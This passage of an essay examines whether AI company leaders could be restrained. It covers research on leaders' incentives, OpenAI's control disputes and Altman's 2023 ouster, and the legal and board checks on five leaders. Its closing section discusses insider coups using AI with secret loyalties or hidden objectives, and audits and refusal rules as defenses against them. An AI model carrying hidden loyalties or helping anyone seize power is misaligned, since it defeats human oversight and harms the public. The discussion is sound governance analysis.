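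Amodei announced another limit at the same time. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. He proposed an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days under a law that would bind every leading company. He is therefore willing to accept a delay four to six times as long if his rivals have to accept it too. This is what one would expect if he believes in the danger but is afraid of falling behind, though it doesn't show whether he fears that because his rivals are less careful or because Anthropic would lose money.

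### Three readings of the record

Leaders may be sincere and cautious, sincere but convinced that a rival would be worse, or moved mainly by money and power.

Early warnings, delays that weren't prompted by an accident, and support for legal liability all suggest sincere caution. But Anthropic's plans still depend on AI that builds better AI, and its cautious measures have been brief. Promises also seem to weaken in practice. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A leader who stopped after a failed safety test, and stayed stopped while a rival overtook him, would provide much stronger evidence of caution.

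The belief that a rival would be worse explains more of what Amodei and Musk have said and done. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei would notice in time, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every developer in the world. Such a pause would remove the fear of rivals, so if Amodei still refused, the reason would have to be his hopes for the technology, his confidence in its safety or his own interests.

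Money and power are hard to rule out as motives. Anthropic's founders have become very rich, and a leader who wanted power would have every reason to talk about public safety. These motives can also coexist with sincere concern about safety. Someone who sincerely believes he is the safest person to build superintelligence will want to stay ahead and in charge, and will behave much like someone who wants power for its own sake. Private messages that contradicted a leader's public reasons would suggest that he mainly wants money or power. So would a pattern of praising regulation in general while fighting every enforceable version of it, which makes the lobbying in Massachusetts more important evidence than another supportive post. If a leader backed rules that reduced his own authority before public pressure made them likely, that would be evidence against those motives.

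For Altman the evidence is more mixed, and Hassabis and Zuckerberg have made fewer public decisions that would test their motives.

Surveys could help reveal the motives of the leaders' employees. In large surveys, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would match humans and how badly things might go, but not why they did the work. Employees could be asked anonymously whether they would accept a lower salary, or a two-year wait for new medicines, in exchange for a safer launch. Even thousands of answers would reveal little about the five leaders, who are too few and too famous to survey anonymously.

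## What power and personal danger do to leaders

Five AI leaders are too few to show much about how leaders in general behave. Researchers have much better records on heads of state and chief executives, including some who died suddenly, some who expected prison if they lost a war, and some who held power for decades. Their behaviour is only a rough guide to what an AI leader might do, because they all needed other people's help and none of them could have killed everyone by mistake.

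### Whether it matters who is in charge

Economic growth often changes when a country changes its leader, but the leader may not be the cause. Voters tend to dismiss governments during recessions, and coups are less common when the economy is growing quickly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of those deaths has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations because an assassin might be reacting to a crisis.

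Their records covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, including 57 whose deaths they could study. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before and the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country. Overall, the changes were larger than chance would explain. They estimate that replacing an average leader with one who is better than about five in six others raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make the country about 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

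Individual leaders mattered most where they faced few constraints. In autocracies, the same improvement in leadership raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, and the effect was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but they studied only about 22 democratic leaders and could have missed a modest effect.

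In *History's Masters*, Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer found a similar pattern among European monarchs between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Monarchs inherited their thrones whatever their abilities, and generations of marriage between relatives left some much less able than others. States did better under able monarchs, but their ability made no difference where a parliament could check their power.

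Neither study shows that unconstrained leaders are worse on average. Average growth hardly changed after the 57 deaths, because some countries had lost good leaders and others had lost bad ones. The World Bank paper *Leader Value Added* points out that Jones and Olken's result is also little help in judging how much any particular leader contributed. Their result shows only that who the leader is matters more when the leader has few constraints.

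Boards often dismiss company chiefs when profits fall, which makes the chiefs' influence hard to study, as it is with heads of state. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, instead used data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to study what happened when chief executives went into hospital. These illnesses had a significant effect on profits and investment, while those of other senior executives had no similar effect. The chief's absence mattered most at growing firms, family-controlled firms and firms in industries that rely on highly skilled staff. It also mattered more when the chief was young.

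A leader can harm a company while still at work. In a 2010 working paper, Bennedsen and colleagues found that Danish firms tended to do worse after a death in the chief executive's immediate family, but not after the death of a board member. The most likely explanation is that grieving chief executives paid less attention to the business.

Shareholders sometimes gain when a chief executive dies. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) examines how the stock market reacted to such deaths and concludes that many chief executives had been reducing the value of their companies. Companies tended to gain value when an old chief executive died. The market's reaction also predicted how the company's performance would change, so shareholders seem to have known which leaders were doing harm, even though those leaders had kept their jobs until they died.

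OpenAI and Anthropic are growing companies that rely on highly skilled staff, so the Danish results suggest that losing a leader would affect them more than most firms. But most of the Danish firms were small or medium-sized, and the researchers measured profit and investment, which can improve while safety gets worse. Jones and Olken looked for changes in war after leaders' deaths and found none, but they might have missed an effect because wars are rare. A fatal launch would be even rarer, and no sample of past leaders can show how much its probability depends on one person.

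Countries can also recover from a bad leader. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986 and his successor changed course. If an AI leader made a fatal mistake, there would be no successor to correct it.

### Leaders who expect punishment

Losing office is much more dangerous for some leaders than for others. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that among leaders who left office in the regular way, such as after an election, only about 8% went into exile, went to prison or were killed as punishment. The figure was 80% for leaders whose opponents removed them irregularly, for example in a coup.

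Suppose a president is losing a war. If he accepts a modest defeat, he will lose office and go to prison. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of winning and staying in power, and an 80% chance of suffering a crushing defeat and going to prison anyway. Since a crushing defeat is no worse for him than a modest one, he fights on, however many of his soldiers die. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". A president who could retire safely after a modest defeat would have a good reason to make peace.

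Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, tested this idea by comparing democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which have features of both. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous. As the theory predicts, wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime was losing. Goemans thinks the same fear explains why German and Russian leaders kept fighting in the First World War after realising they were losing.

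Fear of a coup can also lead to war. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, was purging his inner circle when soldiers loyal to his second-in-command revolted. Amin's forces put down the revolt and chased the survivors into Tanzania, which started a war between the two countries. Goemans argues that Amin's main aim was to deal with the threat from his own army. Amin lost the war but escaped most of the consequences by fleeing abroad, eventually settling in Saudi Arabia.

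Later research has mostly supported the idea that the prospect of punishment makes leaders less willing to give up. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, built a formal model in which leaders concede more for peace when losing office has milder consequences. The model successfully predicted which kinds of undemocratic regime were involved in wars. Prorok (2013) argued that leaders blamed for a civil war have more reason to prolong it when they are losing, because they are more likely to be punished. *Peace at What Price?* (2015) applies similar reasoning to wars between countries, where a leader who had no part in the decision to fight can end the war at less risk to himself.

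In 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London. No foreign country had arrested a former leader for international crimes before, so other leaders now had more reason to fear the same fate. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric, 2014), a working draft, compares leaders who were responsible for atrocities with those who were not. Before 1998, the two groups were about equally likely to go into exile. Afterwards, the leaders responsible for atrocities were about seven times less likely to do so, and civil wars lasted longer when they were in power.

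Much else changed in world politics around that time, so the arrest may not explain the whole difference. Exile also remains possible for a leader with a powerful ally. In 2018, Political Violence at a Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* cited Syria's Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who clung to power because exile had become less safe, but he fled to Russia in December 2024.

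There is still a case for punishing leaders. A dictator who expects a comfortable retirement has less reason to avoid atrocities, and Krcmaric accepts that the threat of prosecution may prevent some. But once a leader has committed atrocities, the same threat can make him more dangerous.

#### A project leader who expects prison

Imagine an AI leader who has hidden a failed safety test from the authorities. He values a successful launch at 100 and his own death at 0, and success would make him too powerful or popular to be prosecuted. The highest launch risk he would accept depends on what would happen to him if he stopped.

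| If he stops the project | Value to him | Highest launch risk he would accept |
|---|---|---|
| He retires in comfort | 90 | 10% |
| He loses his fortune and his reputation | 50 | 50% |
| He goes to prison for life | 20 | 80% |

The prospect of prison makes the leader willing to accept eight times as much risk as he otherwise would. A legislature could therefore punish the concealment of a failed test severely, but reduce the penalty for anyone who confessed and stopped the project before a launch. Research on blame suggests that it might also be safer to replace the leader quickly than to let him try to put things right, because a new leader who had no part in the concealment could stop the project without admitting to a crime.

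The comparison with war has limits. A president who wins a war can still lose an election or be overthrown, while an AI leader with an obedient superintelligence might never have to answer to anyone again, which makes the gamble more attractive. But Amin survived his defeat, and an AI leader who lost this gamble would die with his family and everyone else he cared about. The argument also applies only to a leader who expects severe punishment, such as prison, which is much more frightening than an unfriendly regulator or an expensive lawsuit.

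### Age and the willingness to fight

The argument that mortality is a reason to hurry implies that older leaders will take bigger risks, because they have fewer years to lose. War provides a rough test of this, since a leader who starts one risks his office and sometimes his life.

The first large study seemed to support this prediction. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, by Horowitz, Stam and Rose McDermott, examined more than 100,000 pairings of countries between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. But in personalist regimes, where one person holds power with little restraint from a party or an army, the relative risk of conflict fell as the leader aged.

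However, countries do not choose their leaders at random. Voters who expect a war may prefer an older, more experienced candidate, and the country will then have an older leader and a war even if age has no effect on the leader's decisions. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, addressed this by studying very close elections between candidates of very different ages. Luck largely decides such elections, so the countries where the older candidate narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where the younger one did.

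Contrary to the earlier result, countries were much less likely to enter a military conflict when the older candidate had won. The estimated effect was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the leader's party also controlled the legislature. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that leaders' character matters more when they are secure in office and have more influence over foreign policy. The finding also fits a large body of research showing that people, especially men, become less aggressive with age.

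The comparison of close elections is more convincing for democracies because it removes the most obvious source of error. It does not cover dictators, but the 2005 study also found that conflict became relatively less likely as personalist rulers aged. The two studies give little support to the idea that leaders with little time left are generally reckless.

Findings about older leaders and war are a weaker test of Bostrom's argument, because no war could give an old leader more years to live. An 80-year-old who would never invade a neighbour might still gamble on a superintelligence that could extend their life.

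A ruler's old age can also discourage rebellion. Magni Berton and Panel, in *Alternation through Death*, studied 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that violent rebellion was less likely in dictatorships when the dictator was old. Their explanation is that the opposition can wait for him to die. In democracies, where opponents can wait for the next election, the leader's age made no such difference. If AI let a ruler live for centuries, his opponents would lose this reason to wait, and might rebel sooner or try to stop him before he gained control.

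### What power does to character

Lord Acton said that power tends to corrupt, while Seth Herd claims that secure power tends to improve people. It is hard to tell from history alone who is right, because ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to seek power in the first place. Researchers can separate what power does to people from who seeks it by assigning power at random in experiments.

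#### Experiments

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how much money they and their followers would receive. These leaders could choose an option that increased their own earnings but left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effects of power.

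The followers in these games could not punish or replace their leader, so her power was secure while the game lasted. This is limited evidence against Herd, because the leaders could make money by treating their followers badly, which the ruler he imagines would not need to do, and the games were far too short to show whether people improve over decades.

Power affects people differently. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked some students to write about a time when they had power and others to write about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pot, with more points giving them a better chance of winning a prize. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who had written about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, while those who cared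 a great deal took about 5.5. This suggests that power can bring out a person's existing values, which would make the choice of ruler more important than Herd thinks.

However, studies that try to make people feel powerful for a few minutes have not always held up. In 2010, a study of 42 people reported that standing in a confident posture made them take more risks and changed their hormone levels. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015, participants said they felt more powerful, but neither their hormones nor their willingness to take risks changed. Dana Carney, who led the original study, has since said she does not believe the effect is real. The students' points deserve similar caution until someone repeats that experiment with a much larger group.

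Research on wealth has produced a similar disagreement. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies in which people of higher social class were more likely to lie, cheat or break traffic laws. But when James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop deliberately delivered letters to the wrong homes in the Netherlands, rich households were considerably more likely than poor ones to send them on. That fits Herd's view that people behave better when their lives are comfortable. Sending on a letter takes very little effort, though, and a rich household has no power over the intended recipient.

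#### Rulers who were almost secure

Herd is right that most rulers in history had good reason to be afraid. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner examined 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between AD 600 and 1800. About 22% died violently, including 15% who were murdered, or about one murder for every hundred years of rule. Some of these monarchs' cruelty may have come from fear, and we cannot tell how they would have behaved without that fear.

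Long reigns offer a partial test, because a ruler who has survived for decades is usually safer than one who has just taken power. If ruling makes people worse, economic growth should improve more after the death of a long-serving leader, and if ruling makes them better, growth should suffer. Jones and Olken found that a leader's time in office did not predict how growth would change after the leader's death.

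Growth is a poor measure of character. Jones and Olken also cite research by Clague and colleagues, who found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat stays in power. Herd could welcome this result, but self-interest can explain it. An autocrat who expects to collect taxes for another twenty years gains by letting people build businesses. A ruler whose AI produced everything he needed would have no such reason to protect anyone's property.

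The histories of individual rulers can support either side. During the Roman civil wars, Octavian helped draw up lists of political enemies for his supporters to kill. After he defeated his last rival and became the emperor Augustus, he ruled for about forty years with far less bloodshed. In *On Mercy*, the philosopher Seneca used Augustus as an example to advise the young emperor Nero, but added that he did not consider it mercy when a ruler had merely grown tired of cruelty. Nero began well, according to ancient historians, but later had his mother killed and, after a plot against the throne, ordered Seneca to commit suicide.

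Stalin had defeated every serious rival in his party before 1937, yet in 1937 and 1938 his secret police shot about 680,000 people. Historians disagree about how threatened he felt. A ruler who is safe may still feel threatened, and Herd's argument depends on how he feels. An honest AI could tell a frightened ruler that nobody was plotting against him, but this would calm him only if he believed it.

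No past ruler was perfectly secure, so a defender of Herd could blame insecurity for what Nero, Stalin or any other cruel ruler did. But if no past ruler can count against the claim that perfect security improves people, then none can provide much support for it either. The experiments and the records of long reigns give no sign that power makes people better, although they do not rule out that removing fear and need would help.

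Nero, like every past ruler, needed human helpers. In AD 68 his guards abandoned him, which obedient machines would not have done, and he fled Rome and killed himself.

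## Whether anyone can overrule a project leader today

OpenAI is the only one of the five leaders' companies whose board has dismissed its chief executive, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but lacked the support of the staff and of the company's largest investor. Six years earlier, when OpenAI was still a small charity, its founders had quarrelled over who should control it.

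### The founders' quarrel over control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, partly because its founders did not want one person to control powerful AI. That November, Altman proposed that the board must approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk, the largest donor, wrote the following April that AI should not be "controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of emails made public in later litigation between the two men.

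By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they needed a company that could take investment. Musk wanted to run it and to own 50% to 60% of the shares. In August his adviser Shivon Zilis told him that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, would accept Musk having a lot of control for the first two or three years. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI after that, whatever happened to the founders. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

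Musk still proposed a board in September. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats, which would "unequivocally" give him control at first. He expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. But under the terms in the same email, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors on a board of seven could therefore have stopped it from growing, and Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked. He wrote that he was very tired and that the terms were only approximate, so this may have been an oversight, but the terms as written did not guarantee that he would lose control.

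On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one at DeepMind, and thought it a reason not to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

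In the email, the two men also admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they expected to make money within a few years and thought their shares were good enough. Fortune (2026) quotes blunter private notes from that month, in which Brockman called the negotiation the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The two men did not fully trust Altman either, and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive, since the reasons he gave had changed.

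Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a charity. He left the board in February 2018.

According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified in May 2026 that the other founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk had suggested passing it to his children. If Musk said this, the company would have faced the succession problem that comes with depending on any one person, and control could have passed to heirs nobody had assessed. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, and OpenAI (2024) had already published its own selection of the 2017 emails to discredit Musk's case. Musk described the dispute over control in his own emails, but the remark about his children depends on Altman's word.

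### Five days in November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit, whose board controlled both. By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The independent directors held no shares, and investors had no seat on the board. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval, which on paper was one of the strongest checks on the leader of any technology company.

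Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November. OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman quit that evening.

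The directors had more information but would not share much of it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati, Sutskever and Toner had been documenting Altman's conduct, and directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. At the 2026 trial, Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy.

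Some of the complaints concerned model releases. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Murati claimed that Altman had told her a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. A chief executive can avoid these checks by not telling the board about a release or by persuading colleagues that a model needs no safety review.

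Support for the dismissal collapsed over one weekend. Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to leave if they did neither. On 18 November the chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, which left staff with no serious reason for it. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) reports that Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, first promised to work with Murati and a day later announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit.

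On 20 November the board appointed its second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. The same day about 650 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, and the number soon reached 730, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

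According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the letter alleged that the directors had said destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. In principle they were right, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity may have to close a company that endangers it. But most of the staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued the same research without a charity overseeing them. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

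Altman returned, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Courthouse News reports that jurors in 2026 saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed possible new directors, so Altman had a say in who joined the board that was supposed to oversee him. A law firm hired by the new board reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

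Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017 that the ability to leave would lose its force as the company approached AGI. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could still decide who ran the company by threatening to leave, and they used that threat to restore Sam Altman. They could equally have used it against him. If AI did most of the work, threatening to leave would put no pressure on either the board or the leader.

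One case cannot show that every such attempt would fail. The directors had not prepared Microsoft or the staff, and could not give a convincing public reason even though senior executives had brought them the complaints. A board that published its evidence on the first day might have won. But any board that tries this will probably act in a hurry against someone who knows the staff and investors much better than it does.

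### OpenAI's new structure and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so it has much more control than its shareholding would normally give it.

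The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions for the change. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

However, nearly the same people sit on both boards. In May 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them were also directors of the company, according to Courthouse News. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. If the company's board made a serious mistake, seven of the eight people who could correct it would be the same people who made it. Paul Christiano, who has warned of an AI takeover, has since joined the Foundation's board. He may make disagreement more likely, but the other directors can outvote him.

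It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with a danger, but he would not say whether it had ever asked. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it presented the decision as its own.

Musk tried to overrule Altman through the courts. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had taken about $38 million from him for a charity and used it to build a business. Donors generally have no right to sue over how a charity is run, but Musk argued that the founders had deceived him when he gave the money. He wanted the judge to remove both men from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company and order payment of up to $150 billion to the Foundation (Ruwitch, 2026).

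The case ended on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that jurors never decided whether the founders had broken their promises. Musk's lead lawyer said he would appeal, though IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* adds that the legal team had told the court it had not yet decided how to proceed.

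The trial made Altman, Sutskever, Toner and others answer questions under oath, which no other check on OpenAI had done in public. But a lawsuit is too slow to stop a launch, and this one came from Musk, a rival who had himself tried to take control of OpenAI with a $97 billion offer in 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that the Foundation's directors refused the offer because they did not think one person should control the mission (Lopatto, 2026).

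### Who could stop the other leaders

The other companies' rules differ widely. The table covers only people with formal authority inside each company or its parent. A leader can also halt a release himself, but that does not show whether anyone else could make him do so.

| Leader | Who can remove him | Who can halt a release against his wishes | Whether anyone has used this power |
|---|---|---|---|
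| Altman (OpenAI) | The company's directors, whom the Foundation appoints | The directors or the Foundation's safety committee | Directors removed him in 2023, but he returned. The committee's record is secret |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | The directors, some of whom a trust elects | The directors | No known case |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Nobody, unless he votes for it or gives up his majority | Directors whom he can replace | No known case |
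| Musk (xAI) | Nobody, unless he votes for it or gives up his majority | Directors whom he can replace | No known case |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Pichai, or the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet | Pichai or Alphabet's board | No known case |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that they would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can elect directors who might dismiss him.

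The same document allows a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe in case the trust, which was an experiment, went wrong, but it also lets the company's owners get around the trust. The seven founders now hold just over half of the votes on general matters, which is short of a supermajority but means they would need fewer allies to reach one. If the directors dismissed Amodei, they would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board, because Anthropic's staff might leave with him.

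The trust also acts too slowly to supervise individual releases. Under the safety policy Anthropic published in October 2024, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy, and the company informed the board and the trust. The directors could still have ordered Amodei to stop, but only if they had understood the danger in time.

Zuckerberg has no comparable overseer. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he controls about 60% of Meta's votes while owning roughly an eighth of the company. In 2019 a proposal to replace him with an independent chairman failed, although about two-thirds of the votes cast by other shareholders supported it. Meta's directors can advise him and could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect a new board. He has said that AI should not be in the hands of one company or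 government, though he alone controls Meta.

Musk's position is similar. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. According to regulatory filings from the early 2020s, he held nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes, although he owned less than half of its shares. He therefore has much the same kind of control over xAI and SpaceX that Sutskever and Brockman refused him at OpenAI.

Government agencies can sometimes remove a leader whom shareholders cannot. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. Under a settlement, he stepped down as chairman for at least three years but remained chief executive. The agency acted to protect investors, and it has no similar power over someone who launches an unsafe model but describes it honestly to shareholders.

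Hassabis is the only one of the five who has a boss. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a legal structure that would make them more independent and give an outside body a say over powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis's boss, Sundar Pichai, can therefore overrule him, whether to stop a release or to speed one up. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have power over both men because together they hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

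### Promises and binding duties

Outsiders have more ways to learn about dangerous models than they did two years ago, but few ways to stop one. Some of these depend on the companies' cooperation, and others are laws.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it morally binding. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

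A president can also put pressure on companies by withdrawing government business, because the government is a large customer. But a leader who feared losing government contracts might become less careful. In February 2026, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's models, which punished the company after it had refused to loosen its restrictions.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. An evaluator with an employee's access could find a failed safety test that the company had not disclosed. Unless the company has also given her a veto, she can only object, and the leader who let her in can end the arrangement. A leader will find it harder to ignore her if her contract lets her go to the board, a regulator or the press without permission.

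Several American states have passed laws instead of relying on developers' promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. Some laws, such as Illinois' SB 315, also require outside audits. Audits are useful if auditors can see the models and have a demanding standard to apply. If they only check whether a company is following its own plan, a leader can pass the audit by writing a weaker plan.

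Incident reporting and audit requirements don't make companies get the state's permission to launch. California's fines are also trivial for companies of this size, so the law works mainly by making concealment riskier. The public may still hear little about incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September 2026 that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious ones, that others didn't either, and that he wanted one.

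Companies can also challenge legal requirements in court. California requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, and xAI asked a federal judge to suspend that law. The judge refused, and the dispute went to an appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Disclosing training data would not by itself stop a dangerous launch, but a legal limit on launches would probably face the same kind of challenge.

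Employees are often the first to know that something is wrong. The Californian act protects those whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. This is valuable because companies have had strong ways to keep staff quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after her report. But the act's strongest protection covers a fairly narrow group, which might not include an engineer who stumbled on her chief executive's secret instructions to a model.

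The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The largest fine for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

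These powers are new and largely untested, and they apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. The Commission could make a company withdraw a chatbot from France, but it would have much less authority over a superintelligence that an American leader used only inside his own company. Several of the coups in Forethought's scenarios begin with this kind of internal use.

### Safeguards against abuse by insiders

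Most of these laws address accidents or criminals who misuse a model. Forethought also proposes protections against the people in charge, in response to three dangers: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems. Some companies have adopted parts of these proposals, sometimes for other reasons.

| Proposed safeguard | What exists or has been promised | What is missing |
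|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI must not help anyone seize power | Anthropic's published rules for Claude forbid it | A rule that binds every developer and covers models for internal use |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Researchers have found hidden objectives in test models, and the accord promises outside auditors | A duty to search for loyalties, with enough access to find them |
| Security that holds against senior executives | California requires plans to protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders | Protection against a chief executive who can authorise the change |
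| Information about models and the use of computing power | Safety plans and some incident reports are compulsory | Regular disclosure of what a company's AI is doing internally |
| Access shared among several parties | Competing companies sell similar models, and evaluators have some access | Any right for outsiders to use the best unreleased models |
| Military AI from several suppliers | In 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | A rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup |

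Anthropic's rule for Claude is the clearest attempt to make AI refuse to help with a power grab, as human helpers once might have. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. If training makes Claude follow this rule reliably, millions of copies of Claude would refuse a leader who asked for help with a coup.

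But a company cannot guarantee that its models will follow its published rules, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully apply to some models that the company trains for specialised purposes. A plotter would want a model that isn't bound by such rules. Forethought therefore recommends that AI used for research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. That would make a disloyal model harder to build, although a leader with a few skilled engineers might still build one without AI.

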